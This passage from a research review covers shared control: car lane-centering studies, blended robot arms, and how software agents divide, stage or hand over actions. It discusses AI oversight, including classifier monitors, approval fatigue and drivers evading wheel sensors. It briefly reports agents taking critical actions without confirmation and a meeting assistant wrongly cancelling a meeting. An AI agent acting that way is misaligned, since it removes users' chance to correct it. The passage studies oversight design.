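Very few owners in any group said they would keep their hands off the wheel, so these percentages describe small absolute differences:

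| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centering stays on when the driver steers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allows hands-free driving on some roads | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No hands on the wheel, clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| No hands on the wheel, steady pickup | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| No hands on the wheel, weaving pickup | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Usually or always drive hands-free | 30% | 30% | 33% | 33% |

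With the weaving pickup, about 10% of Tesla and GM owners would have had no hands on the wheel, compared with about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners.

Owners of cooperative systems were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane while the system was on. The difference was 36% on the clear road, 26% with the steady pickup and 29% with the weaving one.

### Habit without knowledge

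Most owners in all four groups thought their system was cooperative. Mueller and colleagues showed them a video of a car moving gently from one side of its lane to the other and asked how their system would respond if they steered like that. The most common answer in every group was that the system would stay on, which is wrong for Tesla's and GM's systems.

If the steering design affects what drivers do, it can apparently do so without their understanding it. Mueller suggests that drivers become less willing to intervene when they have to keep reactivating the system. They could pick up this habit without being able to describe the rule behind it.

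But if Tesla owners often had to reactivate lane centering after steering, more of them should have known that steering turns it off. Many may never steer within the lane while Autopilot is on. If so, they wouldn't learn how it responds, and the extra work of reactivating it couldn't explain their answers.

Across the groups, 13% to 18% of owners said they preferred to be involved in the steering, while 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle it. Owners who thought they drove better than their system were more likely to want to be involved.

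### How much the survey can show

Whether a system allows hands-free driving doesn't explain the main result, because one cooperative and one noncooperative system allow it and the other two don't. Among the systems that allow it, fewer Ford owners than GM owners would have kept their hands off the wheel near the pickup, and among those that don't, fewer Nissan owners than Tesla owners would have.

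A bigger problem is that people choose their cars and the survey had only two brands on each side, so any other difference between the companies or their customers could produce the same pattern. On the clear road, about 28% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would steer to one side of the lane without automation, compared with about 18% of Tesla and GM owners. Either different kinds of drivers buy these cars, or the systems have changed how people drive without them.

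The answers about the steady pickup are better evidence that the design matters. Without automation, an average of 48% would have passed it while keeping to one side of the lane, both for cooperative systems and for the others. With the system on, this fell to 38% for cooperative systems and 30% for the others. The match without automation may be partly luck, since the Ford figure was 40% and the Nissan figure 56%.

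The answers about hands-free driving are also inconsistent. A third of Nissan owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel most or all of the time when using the system, but only 4% said they would do so on the clear road in the video. The other groups show the same gap. People may have given the answer they thought a careful driver should give, or they may have counted brief moments as hands-free driving. Either way, owners of cooperative systems were no less likely to report habitually driving hands-free.

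Mueller and colleagues measured people's intentions, not their steering or crashes. Their survey gives some reason to think that cooperative steering makes people more ready to act when they notice a hazard, but it doesn't show whether they will notice one, because the videos drew everyone's attention to the pickup.

### A month with a Volvo

Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people 2017 Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that shares steering to some extent, and filmed them for four weeks. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS first reported that disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, had more than doubled among ten drivers by the end of the month. It later found errors in the video coding. According to the corrected figures, disengagement had more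 than tripled, and the drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues published the revised analysis in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021).

IIHS gives Pilot Assist its top mark for cooperative steering, but it tested a 2022–24 model. The research used 2017 cars, and Volvo updated their software twice during the study. Volvo told the researchers that the updates let drivers steer more before lane centering became inactive, so the first ten drivers had a less cooperative version than later drivers.

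Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, compared drivers from before, between and after the updates. They counted phone use, eating, grooming and similar activities as distraction, and included only highway driving:

| Drivers | Period | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted without automation | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10) | Weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 12.1% | 1.6 |
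| | Weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 16.8% | 1.0 |
| After the first update (10) | Weeks 1–2 | 7.4% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| | Weeks 3–4 | 24.7% | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9) | Weeks 1–2 | 31.8% | 15.2% | 18.0 |
| | Weeks 3–4 | 33.7% | 18.7% | 7.9 |

Distraction more than tripled in the first two groups, but the figures for the last two weeks come from very little driving. In the second group, ten people were distracted for 24.7% of 0.6 hours, or about nine minutes in total, and a few meals could account for most of it. In the first group, the increase on this measure wasn't statistically significant.

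The third group, which provides far more data, was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start, even though its version allowed the most steering. This doesn't show that the updates increased distraction, because the researchers had recruited these drivers for their highway mileage and their training had emphasized the benefits of the automation. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may adapt to it sooner.

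The second group almost always had at least one hand on the wheel, even while distracted. This supports Petermeijer's doubt, from the debate about shared control in cars, that holding the wheel keeps people mentally engaged. It also means cooperative steering and hands on the wheel aren't enough to keep a driver's attention on the road. None of the drivers used a noncooperative system, though, so they might have been even more distracted with one.

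### Learning what the sensor wants

Tesla's Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and checked with a sensor that detects turning force. If the sensor detected nothing for a while, the car showed a reminder on its display, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who were new to partial automation while they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders. Of these, only 72 went beyond the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

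From the first week to the fourth, the number of first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number of escalated ones fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before it escalated. When a reminder began, they had a hand on the wheel 80% of the time in the first week and 43% in the fourth. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) explains that some used this skill to continue distracting activities, breaking off briefly to stop the alerts.

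These moves were usually a nudge of the steering wheel, but sometimes the turn of a dial, and drivers occasionally nudged the wheel with a knee. The nudge is meant to satisfy the sensor, not to change where the car goes, though it looks like shared control because the person and the machine are both acting on the wheel. The sensor also missed people who were complying. In about half of the first-stage reminders where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel.

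The researchers coded the drivers' behavior only around the reminders, which came when drivers hadn't been moving the wheel, so the figures don't describe the whole month's driving. The study also had no group without reminders, and those drivers might have taken their hands off the wheel even more. But the results show that people can learn to meet a requirement for steering input without paying more attention. A designer who required regular input to a blended robot arm could have the same problem.

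### When the driver's share is zero

Cooperative steering can't help if the driver isn't steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes its investigations of two crashes in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph. Three people in the other cars died. Investigators found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the car before either impact.

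In the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver was distracted by the car's infotainment screen. Ford's camera-based monitoring did little to prevent the distraction because each brief glance at the road reset its timer. The driver in the second crash, in Philadelphia, was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. The monitoring couldn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held up in front of the road.

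BlueCruise has the top mark for cooperative steering, and both Ford drivers could have turned the wheel. In each crash, the driver ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the same obstacle. The crashes show that a driver may not be ready to correct a car even when it is easy to correct, but two crashes can't show whether cooperative systems are more or less dangerous than others. The NTSB recommended that Ford change BlueCruise to reduce speeding and improve driver attention, and called for better monitoring to detect distraction.

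Researchers also disagree about whether lane centering prevents crashes. A November 2025 study from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, found significantly fewer injury crashes of the relevant kinds among cars with lane centering. In June 2026, however, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS said the institute's data showed no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*. Both statements are about lane centering in general, so they don't help to decide whether a system should stay on or switch off when the driver steers.

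### Robot arms at home

The man with quadriplegia who used a wheeled robot at home got its help by choosing an object by name and then handing over control. The daily JACO users whom Herlant and her coauthors interviewed steered their robot arms without blending. So neither study can show whether blending keeps people attentive at home or helps them correct a robot's wrong guess.

How far the evidence from cars applies to a blended arm depends on what the arm does when the user lets go of the joystick. The arm in Collier's experiment moved only while the person was pushing, even when the computer chose the direction. With that arm, the woman with the cup couldn't let go of the joystick to look for her phone, because the arm would stop before finishing the reach. The robot model that Zhou and colleagues tested takes over completely when the user releases the stick, as lane centering does.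 After a month of successful reaches, she might well not be watching when the arm reaches for the wrong cup.

A robot arm can usually stop mid-reach without much danger, unlike a car on a highway, so the arm's designer can more easily require continuous input from the user. But that requirement is a burden for someone with limited hand movement, who may have wanted the robot's help because holding a joystick is tiring.

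## Which software actions can be blended

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that control something continuously, such as a self-driving car, from those that decide separate cases, such as insurance claims. Most of the evidence on blending comes from continuous control, but AI agents mostly take separate actions, one after another.

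### Four conditions for blending

Blending suits a robot arm for four reasons. A movement partway between the person's command and the machine's usually makes sense, unless something like a bottle is in the way. Each step is small, and the next one can correct it. The person can keep pace with the arm. She can also tell what the machine is contributing, if only by watching where the arm goes.

Suppose the woman with the robot arm also has an AI agent on her computer. This table applies the same conditions to six things they might do together. The answers come from reasoning about each action, not from experiments.

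| Action | Sensible in-between actions? | Small, correctable steps? | Can she keep pace? | Can she tell what the agent did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a drawing | Often | Yes | Yes, if they draw together | Mostly |
| Typing text | No | Yes | Only if the agent writes a little at a time | Yes, if the program marks it |
| Clicking a web form | For the pointer, not the click | Until she submits it | Only if the agent slows down | Yes, if she checks each field |
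| Running code | No | Rarely | No | Only from the results |
| Deleting a file | No | Only if there is a copy | Only if the agent waits | Only if it tells her |
| Sending a payment | No | No | Only if the agent waits | Only if it shows her the details |

Among software tasks, drawing is most like steering a robot arm. If the user's hand shakes, the computer can pull their line toward a smooth curve, and the average of the two is still a line. The user sees the result at once and can resist the correction. But some actions in drawing software, such as deleting a layer, are all-or-nothing.

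Text has no in-between actions, since no word is halfway between "accept" and "decline". But it comes in small pieces that are easy to change, so the user and the agent can take very short turns. That stops working when the agent writes a page in the time it takes the user to read a sentence.

On a web form, the computer could blend its pointer movements with hers, as the brain-controlled cursor did, but it can't blend a click. An agent also has little need for a pointer, because it can often fill in a field directly.

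Running code meets almost none of the criteria for blending. A script can change a thousand files before the user has read the first line of its output, and stopping it halfway may be worse than letting it finish, for example if it has deleted the old files but not yet written the new ones.

Payment amounts can be averaged, but the average may not be useful. If a user thinks she owes $100 and the agent thinks she owes $200, a payment of $150 is possible but wrong whichever of them is right.

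### Half of "delete" and half of "keep"

If the agent would delete an old report and the user wants to keep it, an arbitration weight of 0.5 makes no sense, because no action is halfway between deleting a file and keeping it.

The computer could instead mix the probabilities, deleting the file with probability 0.5. This is not a compromise either, because half of the time the whole file is deleted, and the other half the agent has no influence. Jansen and colleagues' wheelchair controller did mix probabilities, but each choice moved the wheelchair only one square, and later moves could make up for a bad one.

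Repeating the choice increases the risk to the file, because the agent has to win only once to delete it. Suppose the agent has only 10% of the control, and the computer chooses again every second while the two disagree. The file survives each choice with probability 0.9, so the chance that it is gone after seven seconds is about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). Giving the agent a small weight therefore protects her much less than it would on a robot arm.

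A compromise would be a third action, such as moving the report to an archive or to a trash folder that empties after 30 days. Averaging can't produce that action, so someone has to build it into the software and give the controller a way to choose it.

### Choosing the nearest good action

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to assist people whose commands come from a short list. The computer estimates how valuable each action would be, discards the poor ones, and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the person's choice. It keeps an action if

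value − worst value ≥ (1 − t) × (best value − worst value)

The tolerance t ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, only the best action is allowed, so the machine has full control. At 1, every action is allowed, so the person always gets her choice.

Suppose the agent values deleting the report at 10, archiving it at 8 and keeping it at 0, and the user chooses "keep". With a tolerance of 0.3, an action needs a value of at least 7. If the designer has defined archiving as closer to keeping than deleting is, the agent archives the report. With a tolerance of 0.1, an action needs a value of at least 9, so the agent deletes the report. The agent always picks an action the software can perform, but it can be the opposite of what the user chose.

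Reddy and colleagues tested the method on *Lunar Lander*, a video game with six possible commands: steer left, right or neither, with the main engine on or off. They measured how close an action was to the player's command by how many of its two parts, steering and engine, matched. The computer didn't know where the landing site was, so it had to learn this from the player's commands. Twelve people played 30 rounds with help and 30 without. All of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. With help, they also landed successfully more often than the computer did alone, but they crashed more often too.

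Reddy and colleagues chose not to have the computer carry out the most valuable action every time, because people steer by watching what their commands do, and their commands get worse if the machine keeps overriding them.

The game has only six commands, but it runs at 50 frames per second, so a wrong command does little damage before the player can correct it. In that respect, playing it is much more like controlling a robot arm than deleting a file. The experiment is good evidence that assistance can work without averaging, but not that it would be safe when a single action can't be undone.

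The game also distinguished between giving no input and choosing to do nothing. When players pressed no key, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the computer flew alone. To do nothing deliberately, they pressed a separate key. Software agents need the same distinction, but they probably shouldn't act alone when the user gives no input. A user who doesn't answer when the agent asks to delete a file may be away from her desk.

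### Completing only what is predictable

A writing assistant can leave the choices to the person by completing only the text she was about to type. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained programming assistants to do this in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They cut off existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the text after each cut was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

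Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The probability of the whole continuation falls with each word, from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The sharp drop at the fourth word suggests she has a decision to make there.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. They didn't know which was which:

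| | Stops at decisions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would rather use the assistant that stopped at decisions, although these averages imply that they accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. They apparently preferred an assistant that wrote less for them but wasted less of their time.

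The threshold in this study was loose, at about 6%, so the assistant could still fail to stop at some real choices. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from the other effects of training. But in simulations where another language model played the programmer, the method beat assistants that had learned to write a fixed or random number of tokens. All the tests used competitive programming problems, which Ellis and colleagues note can be very different from ordinary code.

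Predictability is a poor guide to which actions an agent can safely complete for someone. After a user chooses "delete", she will very likely click "yes, I'm sure". An agent that made that click for her would remove her last chance to notice that she had picked the wrong file.

### Dividing one action into fields

She and the agent can also set different parts of the same action, just as a person and a robot sometimes control different directions of movement. On a payment form, the agent could copy the account number and reference from the invoice while she chooses the recipient, amount and date. The completed form combines their entries without averaging them.

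Sharing control of a payment form is difficult because its fields depend on each other. If the user changes the recipient after the agent has filled in the account number, the money may go to the wrong person even though each field looked right when it was entered, so the user needs to check the whole form before submitting it.

People may also turn a division of labor into a handoff. In another experiment by Reddy and colleagues, four people flew a real drone that had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object. Only the person knew which object, while the computer was better at landing. Each command combined a movement with a rotation, so in principle the person and computer could have worked on both at once. But people first turned the drone toward the object and then let the computer fly to the pad. The settings encouraged this by giving the person full control while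 they pressed a key and the computer full control otherwise.

### Making changes that people can undo

Staging changes, or preparing them without making them final, can sometimes make software actions correctable, like the steps of a robot arm. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that separates an agent's reversible local changes from its effects on the outside world, and holds back those effects until it has checked the whole sequence of actions.

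*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that the user can correct while it is working. The system looks for the earliest action that has lasting effects and conflicts with the correction. It undoes or compensates for the work from that point on, then makes a new plan. In one test, the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue partway through the planning. The agent kept eight of its completed steps and compensated for only one.

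In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as restarting from scratch, which scored 3.17. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for restarting. But it processed slightly more text than restarting did, so it didn't save computing.

This is probably the nearest software equivalent of pushing back against a moving arm, because she can change the agent's course without stopping it or taking over. But as Zhai and colleagues write, "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". For example, better planning can't reverse a payment that has settled.

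Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: the computer must have a full record of it, the user must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They classify a sent email as irreversible because the recipient can't unlearn what it said, while Zhai and colleagues treat it as something the agent can compensate for by sending a correction. Waghmare and Sufi's view seems safer for an email that reveals a secret, but a correction may be enough for one that gives the wrong meeting time.

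Waghmare and Sufi also tested several kinds of undo. When someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. Reopening a closed browser tab with a half-written web form brought back text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a more elaborate editor.

Draft labels for 536 tools that agents can use class about 62% as having no lasting effect, 6% as making changes that the user can undo exactly, and 21% as irreversible. The rest fall in between. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI assistant's help, the ratings matched the draft for only 75, and most of the others were more severe.

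Few systems offer any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had ways to undo outside effects such as payments. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the state before any destructive action and requiring human approval for irreversible actions that affect other systems.

### Separating the proposal from the action

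A blending formula combines two commands into a movement in one step. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) separates this into three stages: one side proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the action is executed only after that evaluation.

In their model, the machine can carry out an action, advise it, ask for authorization or do nothing. The person can carry out an action, consider a proposal, ask for advice or stay passive. These moves are separate from task actions such as "delete the report". If the machine advises deleting the report and the person agrees, the person deletes it. If the machine asks for authorization and the person agrees, the machine deletes it. If the person refuses, they choose what to do instead.

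The model also includes ρ, the probability that she accepts. This probability describes the computer's uncertainty about her decision, so using it is different from deleting a file at random. She still makes the decision, and the result is one complete action.

Shekhar and colleagues illustrate the model with a choice between three bridges. The machine's favorite is worth about 120 points if it acts alone. Left to herself, the person would pick a bridge worth 16.6, because she gives little weight to later rewards. The remaining bridge is worth 132 if she follows the machine's advice to cross it. The average value of giving that advice is

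ρ × 132 + (1 − ρ) × 16.6

Advice is worth more than 120 only if ρ, the probability that she accepts it, is at least about 0.90. If she is paying attention and ρ is 0.95, advice is worth 126. If she is distracted and ρ is 0.2, it is worth only about 40, and the machine would do better alone. In a larger simulation, suggesting crossing at one bridge was also better only when she was attentive enough to be likely to agree.

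These results depend on an assumed formula for when people accept advice, and on the computer having accurate information about how attentive the person is. The experiments had no human participants and didn't include blending. The model is useful mainly because it can represent a refusal, whereas in an average, a firm "no" only reduces the machine's contribution.

### Deciding when to transfer control

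If the person and the agent take turns, something has to determine when control passes between them. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how badly simple rules worked for software assistants that managed meetings in the researchers' own group. At first, an assistant that asked its user a question would wait indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had the assistants decide for themselves if no answer came within five minutes. One assistant wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

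Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with planned sequences, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to buy time, asking again, and only then deciding. The assistant compares sequences by the quality of each side's decisions, the chance of a reply and the cost of waiting. Leaving out the exact timing, the value of asking and then acting is

p × (value of her decision − cost of waiting) + (1 − p) × (value of the agent's decision − cost of waiting)

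where p is the probability that she replies in time.

Suppose her decision is worth 100, waiting subtracts 10 and p is 0.6. If the agent is renaming a file and can easily fix a mistake, its own decision might be worth 95. Asking first is then worth 88, so the formula favors act mode. If the agent is paying a suspicious invoice, its own decision might be worth −50 on average, and asking first but acting on its own if she doesn't reply is worth 30. Asking first and leaving the invoice unpaid if she doesn't reply is worth 46, even if the delay and late fee then subtract 20 in total, so the formula favors advise mode.

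The researchers used the new assistants for months and report that the assistants made sensible choices about when to act and when to ask. Users could also forbid particular actions, since estimates of an action's downsides can be wrong.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that today's agents need rules like these. The rules should take into account delay and decision quality, but also whether an action is reversible, what the agent has permission to do, how reliable its tools are and whether the person is available. Users should be able to set limits without specifying every action. For example, a user might let the agent reschedule routine appointments but not cancel important meetings. Mirsky and colleagues also warn that constant approval requests burden people, and that asking is useless if the person lacks the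 time or knowledge to judge. They base their argument on earlier research and did not test such rules on current agents.

### Which design fits which action

These rules are the strongest argument for discrete modes in software. Most of the hard questions are about whether to act, who may decide and how long to wait, and an arbitration weight can't express the answers. No value of α means "wait until she is back" or "ask someone who has permission". But discrete modes share a drawback with supervised cars, since someone who only answers requests may lose track of the task.

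No experiment described here compares all of these designs on the same software tasks, so the following matches are partly a matter of judgment:

| Kind of action | Design that seems to fit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a pointer or drawing a line | Blending | Experiments with cursors |
| Writing text or code | Completing predictable parts, which the person can reject | One small study of programmers |
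| Filling in a form | Dividing the fields, with the person submitting the form | Reasoning |
| Searching, or changing files that the agent can restore | Act mode, with corrections and undo | Tests with simulated tools |
| Paying, publishing or deleting without a copy | Advise mode, with no automatic action if the person doesn't reply | Formal models and reasoning |

Running code doesn't have its own row because it can do any of these things. If the agent runs a script on a copy of her files, act mode is reasonable because she can inspect the result before replacing the originals. If the script also sends emails, the copy won't help with those, so the agent should ask before it runs that part.

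## Studies of people working alongside software agents

People already share control with software agents. A user may approve an agent's steps, edit its plan, interrupt it or take over from it. In some experimental systems, she can also work on a document at the same time as the agent. The user and agent share control in these cases but don't blend it, because most software actions can't be averaged.

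### How current agents divide control

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agents to find interface features that regulators could require. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples asks an agent to pay a bill in her web browser. Many agents would show her their plan and each step as they work, and let her pause or stop them. At the time of the study, OpenAI's Operator would also have let her take over the browser. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, Operator entered a "watch mode" that required her to supervise it directly and stopped its regular screenshots. Some agents also let users write rules about which actions need approval.

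Feng and colleagues point out weaknesses in these features. A visible plan helps only if it matches what the agent is doing. A stop button doesn't settle whether the agent should finish its current step or what should happen to the steps it just completed. Watch mode can keep people in front of the screen without making them pay attention. Feng and colleagues compare it to the rule that Tesla drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, which drivers in the month-long Tesla study learned to satisfy with an occasional nudge.

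A new default setting can also change how an agent divides control. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands and file changes. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, reported that "auto mode" would become the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers on August 14. In auto mode, a program called a classifier reviews actions instead, separating safe commands from dangerous ones. If it blocks an action three times in a row or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The change moves the default from advise mode to act mode, with a handoff to the user after repeated blocks.

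### Approving every step

If an agent has to ask before each action, the user has complete effective control in principle, but she may not use it to catch mistakes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The 97% figure doesn't prove this by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

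According to the blog Hyrax, which summarizes Anthropic's data, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic was testing its own product, but the very large gap is still strong evidence that asking people to approve every step is a poor way to catch errors. It doesn't show how well people would do if the agent asked only about a few unusual commands.

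Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it would still miss 11% of dangerous actions, which was 116 commands in the test. If people had also reviewed those 116 and caught their usual 13.6%, about 100 would still have run.

Users reject Claude Code's plans much more often than its commands, 39% of the time. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That's plausible, but a plan also contains more choices that someone might dislike. The rejection rates don't show how many of the plans or commands were mistaken.

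Another Anthropic study measured how people's habits change with experience. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, use of full auto-approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual.

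The higher interruption rate among experienced users is encouraging because it suggests that people who stop approving each step still supervise the agent. But some of the rise may occur because people who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to correct it, while those who approve each step can refuse one. An interruption might also add a new request, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors.

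### Letting the agent run and stepping in

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement between advise mode and act mode. Its web browser agent highlights the button or field it wants to use, explains why, and waits up to five seconds. If the user doesn't object, it goes ahead. She can also pause the agent and do some steps herself. The agent receives a record of what she did so that it can continue from there when she lets it resume.

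They tried this on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites, with two language models. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, while Llama 8B is small and much weaker. The step and intervention counts are averages per task:

| | Success | Agent's steps | Person's steps | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
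| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | – |

With GPT-4o, human intervention roughly doubled the agent's success rate, although people stepped in less than once per task on average. They usually did so when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. This is good evidence that people can correct an agent's errors through a handoff, at least when they are watching and the errors are easy to see.

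The evidence that the pair does better than a person alone is weak. The difference between 95% and 89% is fewer than two tasks out of 27, and with the weaker model the pair did worse than the person. Three of the researchers acted as the users, so they knew the system well and had a reason to watch it closely.

Agents have improved a lot since then. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 12% when the test came out to 72.6%, just above the human score of 72.4%. As obvious failures become rarer, people will have less to correct, but they may watch less closely.

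Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, used the same system to study ordinary users. Twenty people each did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choice, which produced a collection of 400 sessions called CowCorpus. On the standard tasks, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps. On their own tasks, they took 0.9 of 7.0. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, but these averages imply only about 500.)

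People sometimes intervened to correct the agent's mistakes, and sometimes to add preferences they hadn't thought to mention. Someone who had asked for toothpaste, for example, might think about the brand only after seeing the agent choose one. People also stepped in when a website was too complicated for the agent, or when the agent was about to do something they couldn't undo.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups. The first almost never intervened. The second stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. The third intervened often and alternated with the agent. The fourth made short corrections early on and then handed control back. All four groups had the same controls, so an agent's design only partly determines how people share the work with it.

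The researchers then trained models to predict when a person would intervene, so that the agent could ask for help only at those moments. Their best model was correct on 85.3% of steps, but always predicting "no intervention" would have been just as accurate, because people left most steps alone. Unlike that rule, the trained model identified some of the interventions, but it scored only 0.30 on a 0-to-1 scale that rewards correctly predicted interventions and penalizes false alarms.

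Sixteen people used an agent with this kind of prediction, and their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those for the original system. One of the six questions was about their sense of control. But 12 of the 16 had never used the original, so the comparison is mostly between different people. The ratings also measure how people felt about the agent, not whether they corrected more of its errors.

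### Editing the plan

Correcting a plan before the agent starts could save a person from correcting each action later. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step, and the researchers analyzed how involving the user at each stage affected trust and results.

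The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user helped carry it out when necessary. But plausible-looking plans could easily mislead people about how far to trust the agent. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that editing plans and supervising steps can correct errors but takes more mental effort. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that people are good at reviewing plans, since someone can read a bad plan carefully and still approve it.

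*Cocoa* (2024) describes a document editor for researchers in which the user can edit the plan while the agent works. Each step, such as searching for papers, is assigned to either the agent or the user, so control is still handed over, but one step at a time. The agent pauses when it reaches one of the user's steps. The user can also correct the result of a step, for example by deleting irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it.

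Sixteen researchers compared an editable plan with a chat window that used the same agent. They rated the plan easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat window. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful the results were. The evidence is therefore better that an editable plan makes people feel in control than that it helps them correct errors.

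With the editable plan, participants spent 33.6% of the session passively looking over the agent's output, compared with 54.1% with the chat window, and 15.2% working on the results, compared with 3.1%. Across all the plans, they edited 28 of the 86 steps and reassigned 15. Some participants changed the plan because the results had given them a new idea, so an edit wasn't necessarily a correction.

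In the lab, most participants assigned nearly everything to the agent, partly because they were curious about what it could do. Seven of them then used the system on their own projects for a week and kept more of the work for themselves, especially deep reading and developing their main ideas. A short experiment may therefore overstate how much people want to delegate.

### Working at the same time

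*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing shared control against handing the whole task to the agent. It provides a workspace where a person and an agent can message each other and both edit a travel plan, a literature review or a data analysis at any time.

In the main study, 99 people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks. Users judged the joint result better than a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews. But the autonomous agent had only the original request, while the collaborating agent could learn what the person wanted as they worked, so the results reflect that extra information as much as shared control. Most of the users' actions were messages or pauses, and only 21% to 32% of their actions changed the work directly.

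Sharing the workspace also didn't guarantee that people could stop mistakes in time. In 18% of the sessions, the agent took a critical action without first asking for confirmation.

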